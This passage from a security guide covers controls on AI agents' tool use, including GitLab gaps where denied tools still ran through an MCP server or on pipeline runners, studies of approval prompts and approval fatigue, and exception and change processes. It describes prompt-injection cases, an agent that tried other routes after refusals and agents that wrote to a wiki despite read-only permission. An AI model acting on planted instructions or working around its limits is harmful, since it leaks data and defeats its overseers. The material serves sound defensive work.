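Hiding a tool from the agent's list is a common example. The agent is less likely to use a tool it can't see, but Millstone and colleagues point out that a hidden tool may still run if something calls it. GitLab found this problem in its own product. Its agents could reach 20 functions both as built-in tools and through GitLab's MCP server, 11 under the same name and nine under different names. When an administrator set one of these tools to Always Deny, the software blocked the built-in version, but the MCP server version still ran. GitLab developers described the problem in a proposed change that extends tool rules to the MCP server,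 so that one rule covers both versions. The change was switched off by default.

According to the same document, a quick test in a chat window can mislead. The software puts the list of denied tools in the model's prompt, and the model then also refuses to use tools with similar names. Someone testing the block with one of those tools would see the agent refuse and conclude that the rule worked, even though the server would have run the call.

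A second gap concerns agents that run in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish code. When an agent works on a runner, the machine that carries out such a job, the runner's permissions override the settings Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. GitLab's documentation lists this as a known issue, and a user may not realise it has happened. *Foundational flows* explains that GitLab's web chat can start a coding agent on a runner in a separate session, where the chat's approval settings do not apply. An engineer could therefore request a change in a chat where the tool requires approval, and the agent on the runner could make it without approval.

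GitLab's *Enforce HITL tool governance for background Duo flows* proposes a separate set of rules for background jobs. These rules can only allow or deny a tool, because nobody is present to answer a question. The first version covers one agent, is off by default, and allows any tool that has no rule, so that existing pipelines keep working. GitLab plans to deny such tools by default after a trial period in which administrators can see what would stop working.

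GitLab has also been moving its checks to the server. KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports that the version released on 19 November enforces tool blocks there and logs every action an agent takes through GitLab's MCP server. The logs mark these actions as the agent's, so auditors can distinguish them from what the user did directly. Previously, companies had to rely on logs from each user's own software.

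Command lines cause a different problem, because one tool can have almost any effect. A rule that permits "run a command" permits reading files, installing programs and sending data. *Flowsh* runs each command in a sandbox instead of trying to predict what it will do, records which files and websites it uses, and keeps any changes to files separate until they pass the checks. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it, even if the request only reads a page. *Flowsh* cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

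Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a developer who saves a policy file with a typing error that turns off every denial. The agent then runs unprotected until somebody spots the error. Microsoft's toolkit checks the form of each policy file when a developer commits a change, when colleagues review it, and when the software is built. It can also test whether a policy would allow a sample call.

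The example company should write a sample call for each of its forbidden flows and run them all whenever someone edits a rule. One call would request a key after the agent has read a ticket, and another would request a key after the agent has opened a note based on a ticket. If a rules file passes the format check but permits either call, its rules are wrong.

These tests check the rules but not whether an agent can bypass them. To check that, the platform team should list every way to reach each function, including chat, code editors, the command line, pipelines and MCP servers. It should then call each denied function directly by every route, without involving a model. The team should also log in to the machine where the support agent runs and try to reach the ticket system without going through the enforcement point. If that works, the machine has a credential or network connection that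 the team needs to remove.

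## Handling approvals, exceptions and changes

The example company's rules require an engineer to approve any reply the support agent bases on source code (path 1) and every deployment (paths 4 and 8). These rules help only if the engineer notices a harmful request, and recent studies found that people often don't. The company also needs a way to relax a rule temporarily and to notice when a change to the agent has made its rules out of date.

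### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, which may look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

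The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact call, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
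| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt stated directly that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing approvers the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts.

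An engineer approving a deployment should see the exact change, the ticket behind it, and whatever else the agent has read in that session. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels for trust and readers, because an attacker can't alter them. The enforcement point should generate the statement of consequences from its own records rather than from the agent's summary, which an attacker may have influenced.

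Even the best prompt let through 24% of unsafe requests. If an attacker sent an approver four such requests, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be about 67%. Approval therefore shouldn't be the only protection on paths 4 and 8. The company could also run automated tests on every change and require a second engineer for any code that can read the live keys.

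### Approving one call and nothing else

The engineer's approval is of little use if the agent can change the request afterwards. Millstone and colleagues require the software to keep a fixed copy of the held call, and an approval releases only that copy. Redpanda's commercial version ties each decision to the approver, the policy version and a digest of the request, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. If the agent edits a deployment after the engineer has read it, the digests no longer match and the engineer has to review it again.

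The software must also stop one approval from releasing two deployments. An approval can't override the data owner's denial or give the agent a credential. The published tests covered holding a call but not resuming it, so the rest of this design has no public test results.

In many products, approving one call also permits others that the user hasn't seen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several, including ChatGPT Actions, that tie approval to a tool rather than to the exact command. Others let the user approve a type of action for a whole session. The example company should turn these options off for deployment. Otherwise, an engineer who approves deploying a spelling correction might also be approving whatever the agent deploys next.

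A refusal can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If an engineer refuses to let the support agent send some code, the enforcement point should block other ways of sending it for the rest of the session.

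### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

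Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. But their only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers came across one dangerous command while trying to finish something else, which is closer to how engineers normally work. The testers also had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have taken less care than usual.

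Some users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in that script to run.

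Asking for approval less often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. One group had to allow or deny every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

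The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on each action separately. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though the study wasn't designed to test that. Some of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended.

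An "ask" rule at the example company only postpones a decision, and the person who makes it later may be busier and know less. The security team should use "ask" only where the answer depends on the case. It could also rotate approvers well before anyone reaches 50 requests in a session.

A second model could handle some of the approvals. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, although the company was making the case for its own product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 papers and open-source systems with commercial agents. It found that commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users can't always control that review. Ordinary software can settle many cases without a person or a second model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a monitor that tracked where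 files came from cut completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor blocked any case it couldn't decide, but the researchers suggest sending those to a person.

### Prudentia and fewer requests

In a February 2026 paper, Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce the number of approval requests without weakening the rules. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the labels and the two checks described in the previous section. Actions that pass the checks go ahead, and the software asks a person only about those that fail.

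Earlier agents of this kind weren't told the rules they were working under, so they often read untrusted text unnecessarily and then needed approval for everything that followed. Prudentia is told which check each tool must pass and what label its session has. Before it opens hidden untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

A person can also endorse the text, which means vouching for it so that the software treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a tool call requiring trusted input, a person can read and endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten jobs without a separate approval for each call.

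The researchers counted the tool calls in completed tasks that would have needed a person's approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, a basic agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 requests on average across the benchmark. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text, reduced it to 18.8. Prudentia needed about 17, or 2.9 times fewer than the basic agent. With o4-mini, its advantage over FIDES was larger. Prudentia needed 19.2 requests and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

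On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approval requests and no attack succeeded. But the ordinary tasks in WASP are posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote. The support agent has to read tickets, so teams can't expect the same result from it.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve legitimate calls and stop harmful ones, which the fatigue studies make hard to accept. Fewer requests should help people pay attention, but endorsement also makes a mistake more harmful, because someone who misses a planted instruction marks the whole text as trusted. Endorsement would suit an internal agent that updates ten calendar entries from one email. The example company should still approve deployments one at a time, since even a legitimate ticket can lead to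 a faulty repair.

### Granting an exception

An exception relaxes a condition on a controlled flow for a limited time, and the data owner grants it. The team requesting it should name the rule, the work it blocks and the smallest change that would help. The team should also provide evidence, such as a sample of calls that approvers recently held. The security team then proposes compensating controls, which replace some of the protection the exception removes.

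The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and period a task needs. They also want expiry timers and a record of each grant when an agent receives delegated authority. The enforcement point should check the expiry date on every call, because a permission checked only once could remain in effect after the exception expires.

Suppose that in February 2027 the company retires an old login method, and customers ask how to update their own software. The answer is usually the same few lines of sample code. Path 1 requires an engineer to approve every reply that draws on source code, and customers are waiting six hours for an answer. The lead developer asks to drop the approval requirement for two weeks, until the company publishes a guide. The details in this record are invented.

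| Entry | Sample code in ticket replies |
|---|---|
| Who asks | The support agent's lead developer |
| Rule relaxed | An engineer approves every reply based on source code |
| Evidence | Of 60 replies held last week, 57 quoted only sample files. Three quoted internal code, and one of those named an internal server. |
| What the exception allows | Replies based on 12 named sample files, in the versions an engineer has read |
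| Compensating controls | A filter for keys and server names; at most 30 lines of code per reply; an engineer reads ten sent replies a day |
| Who signs | Head of engineering, who owns the source code, after advice from the security team |
| Start and expiry | 1 February 2027, 09:00, to 15 February 2027, 09:00 |
| Ends early if | A reply contains code from any other file, or the model or reply tool changes |

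The exception covers only named files because of the three replies that contained internal code. The head of engineering can apply it by relabeling those 12 files as readable by customers. The reader check stays on, and if the agent opens any other code, its reply still goes to an engineer. The exception must apply only to fixed versions of the files, because the agent can change code and could otherwise copy private code into a sample file and then quote it.

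Kolluri and colleagues left this kind of advance release out of Prudentia because whether someone should release private data often depends on the situation. That is a good reason not to relabel a whole repository, but an engineer can read every line of twelve short files before relabeling them.

When the exception expires, replies with sample code need approval again, but the company can't recall code it has already sent. If the guide is late, the developer must submit a new request with new evidence. After a second renewal, the head of engineering should decide whether the files can be public, since a rule that needs constant exceptions probably doesn't fit the work. The security team should add each new exception to the map alongside those already in force, because two exceptions that are harmless separately may together allow a forbidden flow.

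### Why rules go stale

Suppose the developers also give the agent a tool for reading a public web forum where customers discuss the product. The tool reads a copy that the company saves each night, so the agent can't use it to send data out in a web address. It adds an untrusted source but no sink. On the original map, with three sensitive reads and two sinks, the number of paths becomes

2 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 16.

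The agent originally had 8 paths. The company has since removed the secrets tool, which leaves 6. Adding the forum tool would double the number of untrusted sources, and because every path starts at one of these sources, the number of paths would also double, to 12.

Some of the existing rules still work. The lookup tool returns only the verified customer's record, so an instruction planted in the forum can't open anyone else's. But the security team tested the agent only with malicious tickets, which usually affect one session each. Those tests don't cover a malicious forum post, which could reach every session that opens the page.

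| Event | What may have changed | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The sources, sensitive reads or sinks | The labels and the whole map |
| A changed tool description | What the tool does, or which tool the model chooses | The description, the labels and any affected paths |
| A new model | How often attacks and mistakes succeed | The fixed and adaptive tests |
| Wider credentials | The data that an existing tool can reach | The sensitivity labels and the possible loss |
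| An incident or near miss | What the company believed about a path | That path on every agent |

A new model doesn't change the map, but it can make the evidence out of date. In the test Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, none of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode. In the same scenarios, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI later updated its review feature, so these figures may no longer hold.

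### Checking changes in the build pipeline

People forget to request a new analysis, so the build pipeline should start one. The company can keep the list of tools, their labels, the rules and the exceptions in the same repository as the agent's settings. Whenever someone proposes a change, the pipeline would do the following:

1. Fetch each tool's description and compare it with the approved copy.
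2. Rebuild the graph and list every path from untrusted input to a sink.
3. Stop the build if a path has no rule, and name the team that must decide.
4. Run the sample calls for the forbidden flows, plus one call dated just after each exception expires.
5. If the model has changed, rerun the fixed attack tests in a sandbox.

With the forum tool, the third step would stop the build and report the new paths. The adaptive tests need more time, so the security team would schedule them separately.

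Developers can bypass the checks on their own machines, for example by editing a file on GitHub's website, so Microsoft's toolkit, which mosiddi describes, repeats those checks on the server before anyone can merge a change. A final job, which has to succeed, confirms that no other job failed, but it accepts jobs that the pipeline skipped because no relevant file had changed. The example company would therefore have to count model settings as relevant to flow analysis, or a new model could get through without any tests.

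Some changes don't go through the repository. The operator of an outside server can rewrite a tool's description, and an administrator can add permissions to a credential in the system that issued it. The company should run the same check against the live systems every night, and the enforcement point should block any tool whose description no longer matches the approved copy.

Microsoft recommends introducing its checks over four weeks. In the first week, they only warn developers. In the second, an invalid policy file blocks a change, and in the third, any failed check can block one. From the fourth week, the checks can no longer be switched back to warnings.

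Teams can also trial a new rule for tool calls in log-only mode, in which the enforcement point records the calls the rule would have stopped but lets them go ahead. The existing rules must stay in force during the trial. If a stricter rule on replies would have stopped 120 calls in two weeks, and the developers and the data owner agree that 110 were legitimate, the security team should narrow the rule before enforcing it. Log-only mode doesn't suit forbidden flows, where one real leak would do too much harm. It also can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, so the team should test that in a sandbox.

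### The cost of slow review

Teams may avoid these checks if the process takes too long. Markovic reports that in AWS's interviews with 154 executives, several organisations were still using reviews designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The AWS report describes such a policy as "pushing it underground". The interviews don't show how many teams do this, and AWS benefits when companies adopt agents faster. But Kodwani and Vlasov gave the same warning from their experience at DoorDash. Many individual users behave similarly. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

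A team that bypasses the review gets an agent with no owner policy, no map and possibly an employee's full login. A security team that delays a modest request for a month may therefore create more risk than by approving it in a day.

The case for giving agents limited access at first comes partly from the same interviews. AWS advises companies to begin with human approval and give an agent more freedom only once it has proved reliable, like a new employee on probation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend widening access in phases, with continuous evaluation and a way to reverse each step.

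The two positions are compatible if the narrow start is quick. The example company could promise an answer within one working day for any agent that has no untrusted source or no sink, and uses no secrets or regulated data. Other requests could take up to five working days. If the security team missed a deadline, the request would go to the team's manager. Late requests should not be approved automatically, because teams could then get a dangerous flow by waiting.

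An approval record with no refusals is weak evidence for widening an agent's access later. Suppose engineers review 300 deployments and refuse none. By the rule of three, the true refusal rate is probably below 1%. But if engineers catch only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate of harmful requests could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.136, or about 7%. Three months without an incident may also mean only that nobody attacked the agent.

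The company can improve this evidence by adding planted requests to the approval queue that look dangerous but do nothing if approved. If engineers catch nearly all of them, a clean record is much stronger evidence. The company could then let the agent deploy changes to help pages without approval, while still requiring engineers to approve changes to the login system.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
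|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Working days from request to answer, for the median and the slowest tenth | The review takes longer than the work |
| Open exceptions | Number in force, with their age and renewals | A team renews the same exception twice |
| Blocked legitimate calls | The developers and data owner judge 50 random refusals a month | The share rises after a rule changes |
| Planted requests caught | Share that approvers refuse | The share falls during a shift |
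| Unregistered agents | Agents that scans find outside the inventory | The number rises as decisions slow down |

A team can improve almost any of these figures without improving the rules. Refusing every request would shorten the time to decision and catch every planted request, but it would block more legitimate calls. Fewer open exceptions may mean that the rules now fit the work, or that developers have stopped asking for exceptions. If they have stopped asking, the number of unregistered agents will probably rise.
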